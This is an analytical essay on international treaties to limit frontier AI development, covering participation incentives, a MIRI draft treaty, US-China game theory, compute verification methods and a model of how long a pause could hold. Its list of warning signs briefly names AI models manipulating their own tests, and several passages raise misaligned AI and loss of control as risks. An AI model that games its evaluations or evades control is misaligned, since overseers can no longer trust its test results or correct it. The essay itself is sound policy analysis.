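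In setting the conditions for an AI treaty to enter into force, which states must ratify matters more than how many. The Council of Europe's convention can enter into force without the United States or China. A treaty limiting frontier training could instead name the states that must ratify, or require members to hold a given share of the world's AI computing power. Either condition would protect early joiners from restraining themselves while the leading states raced ahead. Naming states would also give each of them a veto over whether the treaty took effect.

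Trade measures penalize states that stay out. With b at 4, a state that joins is always 6 worse off than if it had stayed out, because it gives up 10 and gets back only 4 from its own restraint. Any penalty on outsiders above 6 would bring it in. But a ban on trade between members and non-members hurts both sides, so its effect depends on how many states have already joined. Suppose that trade with each other state is worth 1. A state that joins three members gains trade worth 3 and loses trade worth 16. If there are already 13 members, it gains 13 and loses 6, and the net gain of 7 is more than the 6 it gives up by joining. The remaining states then join too. A minimum participation clause set at 14 could get the treaty to that point.

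The Montreal Protocol is the standard example of a successful treaty. Nearly every country joined it, and Barrett credits its ban on trade between parties and non-parties with deterring free riding and helping to enforce compliance. However, the ozone problem was unusually favourable. The benefits of banning the harmful chemicals exceeded the costs by so much that every industrial country would have wanted a ban at home even if no other country acted. The treaty still had to make a ban attractive to poorer countries, which payments could help with, and stop production from moving to countries outside the treaty, which trade measures dealt with. Because the trade ban protected the members' own efforts, the threat to use it was probably more credible than most.

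The Kyoto Protocol resembled the Montreal Protocol in several respects but, as Barrett noted at the time, had no mechanism to deter free riders. The United States never ratified it, and Canada later withdrew. Comparing the two treaties doesn't isolate the effect of Montreal's trade measures, because cutting fossil fuels was also far more expensive than replacing a family of chemicals. Barrett himself argues that the payoffs to states matter most and that skilful drafting can't make up for bad ones.

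Trade measures look more promising for AI in one respect, because a handful of firms control the most important inputs. According to Scher and colleagues, Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC fabricates about 90% of the most advanced logic chips, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the lithography machines those advanced chips require. A coalition would need only the few governments with authority over those firms, rather than 13 members, to hurt the states it excluded.

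This leverage is weaker against a country that already has many chips or can make its own, and China has a growing domestic industry. The leverage could also weaken over time, because the computation needed to train a model of a given ability has historically fallen about threefold each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations today would take fewer than 10²² within five years, and an outsider could train it on far less hardware. Denying chips to outsiders delays a determined state but can't, by itself, keep it from developing AI permanently.

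A coalition can also pay states to join. With b at 4, a fourth member adds 4 to the payoff of each of the existing three, or 12 in total, and loses only 6 by joining. The three could each pay it 2 to join and still gain. But each founder would end up with 4 while the state they paid got 12, so every state would rather be paid to join than be a founder. Payments work better when it is obvious in advance who will pay and who will be paid, as it is between rich and poor countries.

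Technological rivals might offer knowledge as an incentive to cooperate. *IAEA Solution*, a 2022 draft paper on technology races, considers a bargain in which the leader shares some of its advances and the follower refrains from the most dangerous work. It finds that this may be viable provided the gap between the two is neither too small nor too large.

The remaining approach is to start with a small club of states instead of seeking universal membership. This suits AI because only a few states need to be in it at the start. But if other states would catch up within a couple of years, a closed club only postpones the problem, so it has to either admit more members or stop outsiders from reaching the frontier.

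### A treaty with two powers at its core

A draft treaty by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit, combines most of these remedies. It aims to halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades, until researchers know how to build it safely. It would ban any training run above 10²⁴ operations, a limit that many models already exceeded in 2025. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would need neither. The treaty would also restrict research into better training methods, because limits on computation alone would gradually lose their effect.

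All parties would belong to a coalition governed by an Executive Council, whose only initial members would be the United States and China. The Council would act by consensus, so each member would have a veto. A technical body would run the inspections and keep the rules up to date. Its Director-General could tighten or adjust certain limits immediately in an emergency, but the changes would lapse after thirty days unless the Council approved them. Only the Council could adopt amendments. Other parties could suggest amendments, attend a review conference every three years and, if the Council invited them, take part in its debates.

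Under this arrangement, a French company that wanted to train a medium-sized model would have to report the run beforehand and disclose its training code and data. An American inspector and a Chinese inspector would then visit the facility, and the company could not start until both had approved in writing. The French government would have no equivalent power over runs in California or Shenzhen.

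The draft encourages states to join mainly by offering access to chips. Parties must keep every cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, in declared and monitored facilities, but can otherwise go on buying chips and running existing AI systems. The draft presumes that parties may sell AI chips to each other but not to outsiders. The rules for chipmaking machines are tighter. Even a sale between parties needs the Council's consent, because a state might build up a chip industry inside the treaty and then leave. Outsiders could still rent monitored chips in member countries, though the draft would allow this to be stopped too.

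This is close to the logic of the Montreal Protocol on ozone, under which countries that stayed out lost some trade, but the penalties are harsher. A country that stayed out of this treaty would lose its supply of advanced chips and, if it tried to build superintelligence anyway, could face measures ranging from sanctions to military action. Scher and colleagues justify these penalties by arguing that superintelligence built anywhere would threaten everyone.

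Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips, but China does not recognise it as a state, so including it in a treaty can be awkward even when everyone wants it to take part. The draft borrows a solution from nuclear inspections. Taiwan is not a party to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty but considers itself bound by the treaty's principles, and it admits international inspectors under an agreement that also involves the United States. A similar arrangement could cover its chip factories without settling its status.

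The proposed treaty depends on both the United States and China wanting it. Scher and colleagues think a coalition led by the two countries would attract nearly all other states, which is plausible given what the two could offer and withhold. They concede that neither government was worried enough in 2025 to agree to a halt, and they propose building up to the full treaty in stages, beginning with transparency and confidence-building.

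### Would the leaders join?

Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for each state. This is a stronger claim than saying that both would be better off with mutual restraint, which is true even in a prisoner's dilemma.

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), a study for the American research organisation RAND, reached a more pessimistic result. In the simplest version of its model, the United States and China would both grow fastest by cooperating but end up sabotaging each other. Repeating the game and allowing pre-emptive strikes made the outcome worse. Cooperation became possible only when Root added cumulative dangers such as misuse and AI systems that do not share human aims. Much of the disagreement about whether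 restraint is rational may therefore be about how dangerous AI is.

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, put this into a formula. The guarantees in their title, flexHEGs for short, are proposed devices that would sit alongside AI chips and let their owners prove how they were using them, or block uses that broke agreed rules. Aarne and Petrie give the treaty a value of 1 for each side and give losing the race, or a catastrophe, a value of 0. A state does better inside the treaty if

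value of winning × (1 − risk of catastrophe) × chance of winning < 1.

In their example, winning is worth 1.5 and a race carries a 10% risk of catastrophe. Racing is then the better choice only if a state's chance of winning is above 74%. In an even race, the expected value of racing is about 0.68, well below that of the treaty. Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib, who study the law and philosophy of AI, argued similarly in a 2025 Lawfare essay that a truce makes more sense the closer the contest is, and that it would help both countries obtain transformative AI at about the same time.

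Aarne and Petrie argue that even a state with an 80% chance of winning the race can be better off joining a treaty, given plausible values for winning and for the risk of catastrophe. That is true for some values, but not for those in their own example. There, racing would be worth 1.08 to such a state and joining would be worth 1, so it would stay out. For it to join, the risk of catastrophe would have to exceed about 17%, or winning would have to be worth less than about 1.39. The example also treats defeat by a rival as no better than extinction, which they admit is unrealistic. If defeat is worth something, racing becomes even more attractive.

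In theory, the two should still reach a deal, because the follower can offer concessions to overcome the leader's reluctance. In the same example, the follower has a 20% chance of winning and can expect only 0.27 from a race, compared with 1 from the treaty. It could make concessions that raised the leader's share from 1 to a little over 1.08 and still be much better off than if it raced.

An American government would probably want a lasting lead more than any other concession, and China may refuse to grant it. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) argues that China will not agree to slow down on terms that put it permanently in second place. Similarly, a commentary in Chinese state media, Global Times' *US should not view AI devt through lens of ‘hegemonic preservation’*, says that China will not give up its right to develop advanced technology and that talk of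 "arms control" could write existing disparities into international rules. The commentary is not a negotiating position, but a Chinese government that wanted to prepare its public for second place would be unlikely to have encouraged it.

Salib and Goldstein conclude that the United States should be ready to threaten to throttle China in order to get a mutual deal. In the formula, throttling lowers the expected value of racing for China but raises it for the United States. If the United States has a 60% chance of winning, racing is worth 0.81 to it and an equal treaty is attractive. If throttling raises that chance to 80%, racing is worth 1.08 and the United States no longer wants the treaty it was bargaining for. The threat is therefore most useful if it isn't carried out, because successful throttling would weaken the United States' own reason to settle and give China another reason to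 build its own chips.

A state confident of keeping its lead in AI is the hardest to recruit, even to a modest agreement. War on the Rocks' *Proving the Negative* considers a treaty that would only require the two powers to declare large training runs in advance and accept monitoring of them. This could still put off a leader that expected a durable, decisive advantage, because declaring its runs would warn its rival and weaken that advantage. The treaty is most plausible when neither side can be sure that a lead will last.

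A leader also has reason to hold back because racing could provoke an attack. Patell and Guest (2026) point out in *Demonstrating Restraint* that adversaries become more likely to take extreme preventive action if they see American AI development as a severe enough threat. The United States could reduce that danger by showing that it would not use powerful AI to threaten other nations' survival. If racing also carried a 10% chance of a ruinous preventive attack, the 80% favourite's expected value from racing would fall from 1.08 to about 0.97, and an equal treaty would become the better choice. The risk of such an attack therefore gives a follower some bargaining power even when it is losing the race.

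These calculations do not describe how the two governments have behaved. In September 2026, Trump rejected calls for international cooperation in his speech to the United Nations and wanted to leave AI development largely as it was, according to The Indian Express' *US and China are unlikely to limit the development of increasingly capable*, an opinion article written after the Trump–Xi summit. Xi spoke of human control, and China did so again in November. The article argues that incident reporting is more feasible than any limit on capability, which seems right for the near term. In the models, restraint could be in the leaders' interest at levels of risk that many experts find believable, but the leaders would also have to believe the risk is that high.

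### The states outside the core

If the United States and China agreed on a treaty, other countries could fairly object that they had been left out. Under the MIRI draft, India could sign and open its data centres to inspection but have no vote on the limits. The United States and China could change India's obligations between themselves, and India would lose access to chips if it refused to join. Countries that had no part in creating the danger might see this as two rivals dividing up a technology.

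Scher and colleagues reply that the arrangement reflects who already holds power over AI, and that a small Council can respond quickly as the field changes. They expect that other states with significant power or leverage could gain seats. They also expect that governments that come to understand the danger will want the treaty for their own protection, whoever runs it.

The nuclear precedent gives this reply some support. The Non-Proliferation Treaty has 191 parties even though it is openly unequal, letting five states keep nuclear weapons and forbidding them to everyone else. The MIRI draft is fairer in one way, because the same ceiling on training would apply to the United States and China. But both could keep using powerful models trained before the treaty began, and latecomers could not train equivalents, so much of the existing inequality would remain.

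Near-universal membership in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty also did not stop nuclear weapons from spreading. India, Pakistan and Israel acquired them without joining the treaty, and North Korea did so after leaving it. The world has so far survived those exceptions. Scher and colleagues regard a single superintelligence built outside their proposed treaty as comparable to a mass nuclear exchange, so by their standard even one determined outsider would be too many. That makes the consent of middle powers more valuable than the draft's voting rules imply.

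Giving other parties seats on the Council would let each of them block an urgently needed tightening of the limits, because the Council decides by consensus. They could instead have votes without vetoes, but the draft doesn't provide for this. It leaves Council seats to negotiation. The Netherlands could bargain with its lithography machines and South Korea with its memory chips, but a country that had nothing the two powers needed would have to accept their terms or stay outside.

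## Detecting violations in time to respond

A state that joins an AI treaty can still break it in secret, so the other parties need a way to check what it is doing. David Sacks, who advises President Trump on AI, thinks this is impossible with China. "In this case, we don't have trust and we can't verify," he said in September 2026, according to the Associated Press's *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026).

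Verification, the means by which parties check whether others comply, has to make detection likely, since a state that expects to escape notice has little to fear from any penalty. It also has to detect violations early enough for other parties to respond. If a secret training run would give a state a lasting lead after four months, inspections that were certain to find it in the sixth month would come too late to prevent that lead.

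The response window is the time a state has to act between a rival's secret violation and the point when that violation becomes decisive. Detection takes up only part of this window, because governments must also interpret the evidence and respond. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), an economic model of a pause in frontier AI, cites a 1989 American assessment that treated these tasks separately when considering how to verify cuts in long-range nuclear weapons.

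Sometimes a violation takes so long to carry out that a treaty needs no inspectors to catch it in time. The naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 limited battleships but had no inspection system. Battleships took years to build and were hard to hide, so other countries could rely on spies and newspapers to reveal a new one while their navies still had time to respond.

### Biological weapons and nuclear material

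The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans states from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons, but it has no inspection system. A state that suspects a breach can complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The Soviet Union, one of the three governments that keep the convention's official records, went on to run a secret biological weapons programme that employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people, and the Soviet government blamed bad meat. Western governments learned how large the programme was only after a senior scientist defected in 1989. Boris Yeltsin, Russia's president, admitted to the programme in 1992.

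According to *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019), Iraq hid most of its biological weapons programme for years after the 1991 Gulf War, until Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected over a family dispute. Defectors can be excellent sources, but states can't count on one coming forward while there is still time to respond.

Nuclear safeguards work more like an audit. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons may run reactors and make fuel, but they must declare their nuclear material and let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) count it. Inspectors compare what came into a plant with what went out and what is left. The agency sets its timetable by how quickly material could be made into a weapon. It aims to notice within about a month if a bomb's worth of separated plutonium is missing, but allows a year for low-enriched uranium, which needs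 much more processing.

Counting declared material reveals little about material that a state never declared. Iraq belonged to the treaty and admitted inspectors, yet it hid how far its nuclear weapons programme had come until after the Gulf War. The IAEA later gained wider powers to look for undeclared work, but only in states that agree to them.

States accepted inspectors for nuclear material but not for biological agents, even though nuclear plants are also hard to judge from outside, since the same equipment can enrich uranium for a power station or a bomb. Vaynman and Volpe (2023) compared 24 military technologies in *Dual Use Deception*. They think states accepted nuclear inspections because nuclear technology occupies a niche, so an inspector who sees everything in a civilian reactor learns very little about the country's army or the rest of its industry. In 1967, West German officials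 worried that Soviet inspectors would steal nuclear trade secrets, but they did not mention any wider military risk. They also thought inspections would help by showing Moscow that West Germany wasn't building a bomb.

### What inspections give away

Arms races are expensive for both sides, and with close enough monitoring, neither could gain by cheating. Coe and Vaynman therefore find it puzzling that arms control is so rare. They argue that fear of secret cheating doesn't explain this, because a state can always prove its compliance by letting the other side inspect it.

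They argue that monitoring reveals more than whether a state is complying. An inspector who confirms that a base holds no banned missiles also learns how to attack the base. In their model, one state might arm and another monitors it. A deal requires enough monitoring to deter the first state from cheating, but not so much that the second would rather use what it has learned than keep the deal. If no level of monitoring meets both conditions, no deal is possible. If monitoring revealed only whether the first state was complying, a deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat.

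Their most striking case is Iraq, which had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996 and could have avoided an invasion by proving this. But proof required inspections of Saddam's palaces and of the office that both hid weapons programmes and ran his personal security. The United States was trying to overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. In recordings captured after the invasion, Saddam and his officials discuss the danger that inspections posed to the regime. American officials mostly took his obstruction as evidence that he had weapons to hide.

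Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections of its land and air forces partly because they would have shown how weak those forces were. France might then have stopped believing that Britain could defend it.

States have sometimes found a way around the problem. Talks on banning intermediate-range nuclear missiles stalled in the early 1980s over an American demand for inspections anywhere at any time, which American officials eventually realised they couldn't accept on their own territory. The 1987 treaty used narrower inspections that both sides judged good enough. At a missile factory, for example, a sensor could show whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of the others. Coe and Vaynman chose their own cases, and other things also changed between the two rounds of talks, including the Soviet leadership. But the archives show that officials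 on several sides worried about this trade-off.

AI looks difficult by this standard. Vaynman and Volpe place it in a "dead zone", where military uses look like civilian ones and the technology is used so widely in the economy and the armed forces that inspectors would see far too much. They expect attempts to control military AI to fail, and suggest that states regulate behaviour instead of capabilities. They admit that this means responding only after the damage has occurred, which is little help if the damage is loss of control over a superintelligent system.

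Their pessimism applies less to a limit on the size of training runs. To enforce a ban on military AI, an inspector has to work out what a system is for. A limit on training runs covers chatbots and targeting systems alike, so the inspector only has to measure the computation. Inspection could still expose sensitive information, because a data centre that trains frontier models may also hold trade secrets, customers' data and military work.

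### What inspectors could check

Proposals for verifying AI agreements mostly start with chips, which are physical, made by a few companies, and use a lot of electricity. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) judged that verification is probably feasible even at short notice, given a great deal of political will, but that the vast majority of methods would first need years of research. The table combines their judgements with those of later reviews.

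| What to check | Method | How ready it is | Main difficulty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Number of chips at a declared site | Inspectors count them, and cameras show that they stay there | Ready now | Inspectors have to enter the site |
| Where a chip is | Trusted servers time its replies | New, but uses existing technology | Chips may need better security |
| Whether a site is doing heavy computing | Measuring electricity use | Ready for rough checks | Climate models and other heavy work look similar |
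| How much computation a chip has done | A secure counter on or beside the chip | Needs years of research | Chips already in use may lack it |
| Whether a declared training run is genuine | Running part of it again | Needs development | Both sides must trust the computers that repeat it |
| What a model can do | Joint tests on secure hardware | Simple versions are close | The science of testing is immature |
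| What researchers are working on | Interviews, protection for whistleblowers, review of training methods | Interviews are ready now | Reviews cover only declared sites |

Timing a chip's replies to a server shows how far away the chip can be, because no signal travels faster than light. If the chip replies within two milliseconds, it must be within 300 kilometres of the server. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) rates this method as highly effective and not invasive, and suggests trying such methods on American export controls before a treaty depends on them.

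Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, divide the work into three tasks: keeping monitored chips to permitted uses, bringing every new chip into a monitored site, and finding existing chips that nobody declared. They think inspectors could do the first two with today's technology. In the worst case, an authority could cut the power to a data centre or stop production at the handful of factories that make advanced chips. Their judgement is only about engineering. A government would still need an extraordinary reason to halt the world's supply of advanced chips.

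Finding undeclared chips is the weak point, as it was with nuclear material. Epoch AI, a research group, used public sources to trace 15.7 million of the world's roughly 20.2 million frontier AI chips to their owners, but it could identify the facilities housing only 15% of the total. Epoch was looking only for large sites and had no inspectors or spies, so governments could do better. If they also tracked every chip made after the treaty began, they would need to search thoroughly for existing chips only once. The search gets harder as dangerous models require less computation, because smaller facilities are then enough to build them and are harder to tell from ordinary buildings.

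Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rated 20 hardware methods and found that those most needed for treaties tend to be the least mature. Ansari cites an estimate that secure counters on chips would take 18 months to four years to develop, then another four years to become common enough. If the work had begun when the study appeared in April 2026, inspectors could have started relying on them some time between late 2031 and 2034. Ansari adds that the hardware does not have to be tamper-proof, since it may be enough for tampering to leave a trace, as it does with the seals that nuclear inspectors use.

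Scher and Thiergart point out that physical access can often replace missing technology. This makes an early agreement possible, but each side has to expose more, because an inspector who walks through a data centre and reads its records learns far more than a secure counter would reveal. The less mature the technology, the greater this exposure, and the harder it is to satisfy both of Coe and Vaynman's conditions.

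Research on verification could therefore do for AI what the factory sensor did for missiles. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) presents a method for recording the traffic between a data centre and the outside world. The record is raw evidence of how the site used its computing power, but inspectors would still have to work out whether that use was allowed.

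Limits on research are harder to check than limits on computation. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) proposes that inspectors review training runs for new methods and training data for banned improvements, but such reviews can't rule out progress in a secret data centre. Scher and colleagues built the MIRI draft around verification because the parties would not trust each other, and it would need checks on both research and computation.

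### How long a pause could hold

Gan's model, published in November 2026, combines the chance of detection, its cost and the time available to respond. Gan uses it to test Plan A, an idea from the AI Futures Project in which the United States and China pause frontier development in 2035 and restart in 2040. The model has only a leader and a follower, and its main example is a 36-month pause in which both stop advancing their AI models but continue safety research.

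Without monitoring, the two governments face a prisoner's dilemma. Each gets a payoff of 2.5 if both pause and 1.0 if both race. If one advances undetected while the other pauses, the one that advances gets 3.2 and the other gets 0.6.

The payoffs rest on several assumptions. Survival is worth 1 to each government and full strategic control another 4, which they share equally unless one breaks out. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if both pause, 20% if one advances and 40% if both do. Developing lowers a government's payoff by 0.8 and pausing lowers it by 0.2. A mutual pause then gives each government 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5, and a successful breakout gives the one that advances 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 = 3.2.

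If one side is cheating, monitoring uncovers it at random, at an average rate of m times a month. The chance of this happening within a window of w months is

1 − e^(−mw).

If the other government finds out in time, it resumes its own development and the cheating government gets only 1.0. The average payoff from cheating is therefore 1.0 + 2.2e^(−mw). A government will comply if this is no more than 2.5, so m must be at least ln(2.2/1.5)/w, or about 0.383/w, and halving the window w doubles the monitoring m needed.

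But monitoring also costs each government 27m. A pause is worth 1.5 more than a race, so neither will join unless m is at most 1.5/27, or about 0.056 a month. The two limits meet at a window of 6.89 months. If the window is shorter, the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs more than the agreement is worth.

At the start of the pause, the window is comfortably longer. The follower is six months behind but would need 12 months to catch up with a leader that had stopped. This is because about 81% of the follower's progress initially comes from the leader's advances spreading to it, and it has less left to copy as it gets closer.

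Both countries keep adding computing power during the pause. In the model, it doubles every six months, which doubles research capacity every year. A secret programme that starts later therefore catches up faster, even though the gap between the two countries' AI models hasn't changed.

| Month of the pause | Response window (months) | Monitoring needed (m) | Payoff after paying for it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
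| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 0.037 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

The window reaches 6.89 months in month 18.9. After that, both governments would rather race, which pays 1.0, than pay for enough monitoring.

In this example, the minimum monitoring needed for deterrence catches only 32% of cheating attempts in time. That is enough because a mutual pause is already attractive and a government that is caught loses a lot. But if a government cheated anyway, through miscalculation or because it valued winning more than Gan assumes, it would succeed 68% of the time. A state that feared even one successful breakout would find this minimum alarming. Cutting the success rate to 10% at the start of the pause would require an m of about 0.19, more than three times what either government would pay.

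#### What would change the date

If monitoring cost half as much, a window of 3.45 months would be enough, and the pause could hold through month 31.8. The model stops applying at that point, but cooperation doesn't fail, because the scheduled restart is so close that a cheat would run out of time to catch up. If monitoring cost twice as much, the pause could never start.

Gan counts only the resources that monitoring uses and leaves out the secrets it exposes. One crude way to include those secrets is to raise the cost of monitoring, and doubling it would be enough to rule out the agreement. Monitoring technology that revealed fewer secrets could therefore help as much as cheaper technology.

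The two governments could also agree to do the same amount of safety research and verify it. In Gan's illustration, this lowers the risk of catastrophe during cooperation from 10% to 6.8%. That makes cooperation more attractive relative to cheating, so the pause holds through month 25.5. A slower response would shorten the pause. If a government needed two months to restart its programme after discovering a violation, the pause would hold only through month 10.9 instead of month 18.9.

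The closer rivals are in computing power, the less time they have to detect a violation and respond. A follower six months behind but with as much computing power as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months, and at the baseline cost no pause could start. Aarne and Petrie find that an even race makes a treaty more attractive, so evenly matched rivals may have the most reason to want a pause and the greatest difficulty in policing one.

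The growth of computing power matters about as much as the cost of monitoring. If computing power doubled every three months instead of six, the pause would hold only through month 10.9. An agreement that limited the supply of new chips as well as the size of training runs would presumably last longer. Gan also assumes that a cheating follower can use its whole ordinary research programme. If inspectors confined it to a small stock of undeclared chips, the window would be longer and detection more likely.

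#### What the model assumes

The dates are much less well supported than the mechanism. Gan has no evidence for the values that governments place on survival and control, and chose the game's costs and risks as illustrations. The follower's six-month lag and 12-month catch-up time are judgements by the AI Futures Project. The main example fixes the leader's window for getting away with cheating at 12 months. If that window shrinks too, the date can come as early as month 12.4. The model also assumes that inspectors never raise a false alarm, which is optimistic because many kinds of heavy computing look like training from outside.

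A breakout also has to be decisive as soon as the follower passes the paused leader. In Gan's simulation, a leader that pauses for the full 36 months falls behind for a while but still finishes first, so the follower's cheating matters only if a temporary lead is useful in itself.

The model also does not predict that governments would cooperate. Affordable monitoring turns the dilemma into an assurance game, in which both sides racing is still an equilibrium, so each side will keep to the pause only if it expects the other to do the same.

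Greater danger can make a pause harder to enforce. When Gan replaced the game's mild risks with those of the underlying scenario, in which a race carries an 80% chance of catastrophe, the leader preferred to keep waiting even after catching the follower cheating. So its threat to restart was not credible, and no amount of monitoring could deter the follower. The threat became credible only after about six months of safety research had made a race less deadly, and cooperation could last from then until month 10.4.

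### Warning signs instead of a long pause

Shlomit Wagman chaired the risk group of the Financial Action Task Force, which sets international standards against money laundering and terrorist financing. In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (Wagman, 2026), she proposes that the two governments, rather than starting with a pause, agree in advance on warning signs of catastrophe and on which kinds of development will slow or stop when those signs appear. The signs could include AI doing a rapidly growing share of AI research, models trying to manipulate their tests, sharp gains in dangerous biological or cyber abilities, and unusual increases in computing power.

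This requires much less agreement than a permanent limit on the speed of AI development. The two governments must both want to avoid losing control of AI, but they can disagree about privacy, censorship and military AI. Each could also sign while believing that a slowdown would never be needed.

Wagman says that cooperation doesn't require trust, but it still requires verification. She accepts that perfect checking is impossible and wants cheating to be detectable and to carry serious enough consequences that compliance makes strategic sense, which is close to Gan's condition for deterrence. Once the two countries paused development, they would be in a situation like the one Gan describes, with the same shrinking window. They would probably also be at a more dangerous stage, with AI already speeding up research. But they could build and test the inspection system before the pause.

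Wagman's earlier article, *I helped design the system that brought down ISIS financing* (2026), rejects nuclear arms control as a model because private companies develop AI on commercial infrastructure spread around the world. She prefers the financial system's model, in which independent experts review how well countries and companies meet shared standards, and poor performers face growing costs. She says this changed behaviour at scale without decades of treaty ratification. But full reviews of a country are years apart, and in Gan's example a government has less than 12 months to respond. A financial system can also survive some money laundering, whereas one undetected breakout might be decisive. Expert reviews could show whether a country's safeguards were generally sound, but monitoring the warning signs would require a much faster system.

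Some of those signs are visible only from inside a company. A rival government can't easily tell how much of a laboratory's research is done by AI, and the laboratory's own government may not want to share that information. Governments also can't test each other's unreleased models, but dangerous abilities are easier to check once a model is public. According to the Associated Press, China is promoting open-source models, while most leading American models are closed, and OpenAI and Anthropic restrict access to theirs in China. Washington can therefore download and test many Chinese models, but Beijing can't do the same with most of the leading American ones.

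## Enforcement against states that break the rules

Detecting a violation helps only if somebody responds to it. Under the naval treaties of the 1920s and 1930s, new battleships could be detected without inspectors, but governments broke the limits in smaller ways, and often nothing followed. *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996) describes two American aircraft carriers that weighed nearly 36,000 tons when the limit was 33,000, and Italian and Japanese cruisers that were 20% bigger than their governments had said. American officials missed most of Japan's violations, and domestic politics held them back from acting on the ones they knew about. Fred Iklé, an American strategist, raised the problem in a 1961 article, "After Detection—What?"

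Enforcement covers any penalty that other states impose in response to a violation, and any benefit they withdraw from the violator. A fine is enforcement, and so is a rival's decision to resume work that both sides had promised to stop. Scholars have argued since the 1990s about how much enforcement treaties need.

### The case against penalties

Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes, American lawyers who had served in government, argued that states keep most of their treaty promises, for reasons that have little to do with fear of punishment. Downs and his co-authors call this position the managerial school. In its view, most violations result from causes such as ambiguous treaty language, a government's lack of means to do what it promised, or social and economic changes that nobody can control, rather than from bad faith.

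All of this could happen under an AI treaty. If a treaty capped the computation in a single training run, a company might honestly believe that two linked runs counted separately. Its government might have too few technical staff to notice. A new training method might also make the cap far more burdensome than it was when the parties agreed to it.

Managerialists treat such a breach as a problem for the parties to solve together. They would clarify the text, give technical or financial help to states that can't comply, and make every party's conduct easier to observe. They consider transparency most important, because a state that expects others to find out has less to gain from cheating, even if no sanctions follow.

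Chayes and Chayes also think sanctions work badly. Sanctions succeed mostly against weak countries, and only major powers can impose them alone, so they look more like bullying than law. Retaliation within the treaty is hard to limit to the violator. A country that answers its neighbour's pollution by polluting more harms everyone downwind, including states that complied. Chayes and Chayes also warned, borrowing a phrase from the political scientist Robert Axelrod, of "a long echo of alternating retaliations" that could do far more harm than a minor breach.

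### Easy treaties and deep ones

Downs and colleagues accept that compliance is high and punishment is rare, but they deny that this shows penalties are unnecessary. They explain why with a story about school orchestras.

A school board member wants to know whether cuts to the music budget have done any harm. She attends fifteen concerts in her own district, where orchestras now rehearse 75% less, and fifteen in a district that made no cuts. The players make about the same small number of mistakes in both, so she concludes that rehearsals are a waste of money. But no orchestra wants to embarrass itself, so the ones that rehearse less may have switched from Mahler to easier pieces by Haydn. Counting mistakes would not show this.

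States rarely spend years negotiating an agreement that they expect everyone to break, so most existing treaties are ones that states can keep without much pressure. A high rate of compliance could therefore mean either that states would keep any promise or that they make only easy ones. Distinguishing between these explanations requires looking at the depth of cooperation, meaning how much a treaty demands of its members.

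Downs and his co-authors explain the logic using a repeated prisoner's dilemma between two countries that start out charging a 100% tariff on each other's goods. If one cheats on a tariff-cutting treaty, the other suspends the treaty for a set number of periods, and both return to 100% tariffs.

In the example, each period counts for 95% as much as the one before it, which corresponds to an interest rate of about 5%. Losing the treaty for two periods costs the cheat

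0.95 + 0.95² ≈ 1.85

times the benefit of one period under the treaty. Losing it forever costs

0.95 / (1 − 0.95) = 19

times that benefit.

Cutting tariffs by 5% requires the threat of a two-period punishment. Deeper cuts require longer punishments because the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of the treaty. In the model's approximation for small cuts, doubling the cut roughly doubles the benefit but quadruples what a government can gain by cheating. An endless punishment is about ten times as heavy as a two-period one, but in this example it supports a cut of at most 37.19%, about seven and a half times as deep as the 5% cut. Any larger cut would collapse, even if both governments wanted it.

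The figure of 0.95 rests on the assumption that the future will arrive and still matter, which is less certain in a race to build transformative AI. If there were an even chance in every period that the contest would be over before any punishment could begin, the 0.95 would fall to 0.475, and an endless punishment would take away only about 0.9 times one period's benefit from cheating. In the original example, a one-period punishment takes away 0.95 times that benefit, which was already too little to sustain a 5% cut. A short response window therefore makes violations harder to punish as well as harder to catch.

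In the model, the violator must lose at least as much from the punishment as it gained from the violation. The punishment doesn't have to resemble the offence or compensate the victim. Downs (1998), in *Enforcement and the Evolution of Cooperation*, adds that states can punish in a different field, by cancelling a loan or breaking off unrelated talks. This partly answers the managerialists' point about aim, since states don't have to respond to pollution by polluting.

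### What demanding treaties have looked like

If Downs and his colleagues are right, treaties without penalties should mostly be shallow, requiring little that states wouldn't do anyway. Their review of American arms control since 1945 fits this fairly well. The first strategic arms agreement, in 1972, froze missile launchers at about the numbers the United States and the Soviet Union already had or were building. Both governments kept to the limits of SALT II for years without ratifying it, but this is less impressive because the treaty allowed the total number of nuclear weapons to rise by 50% to 70%.

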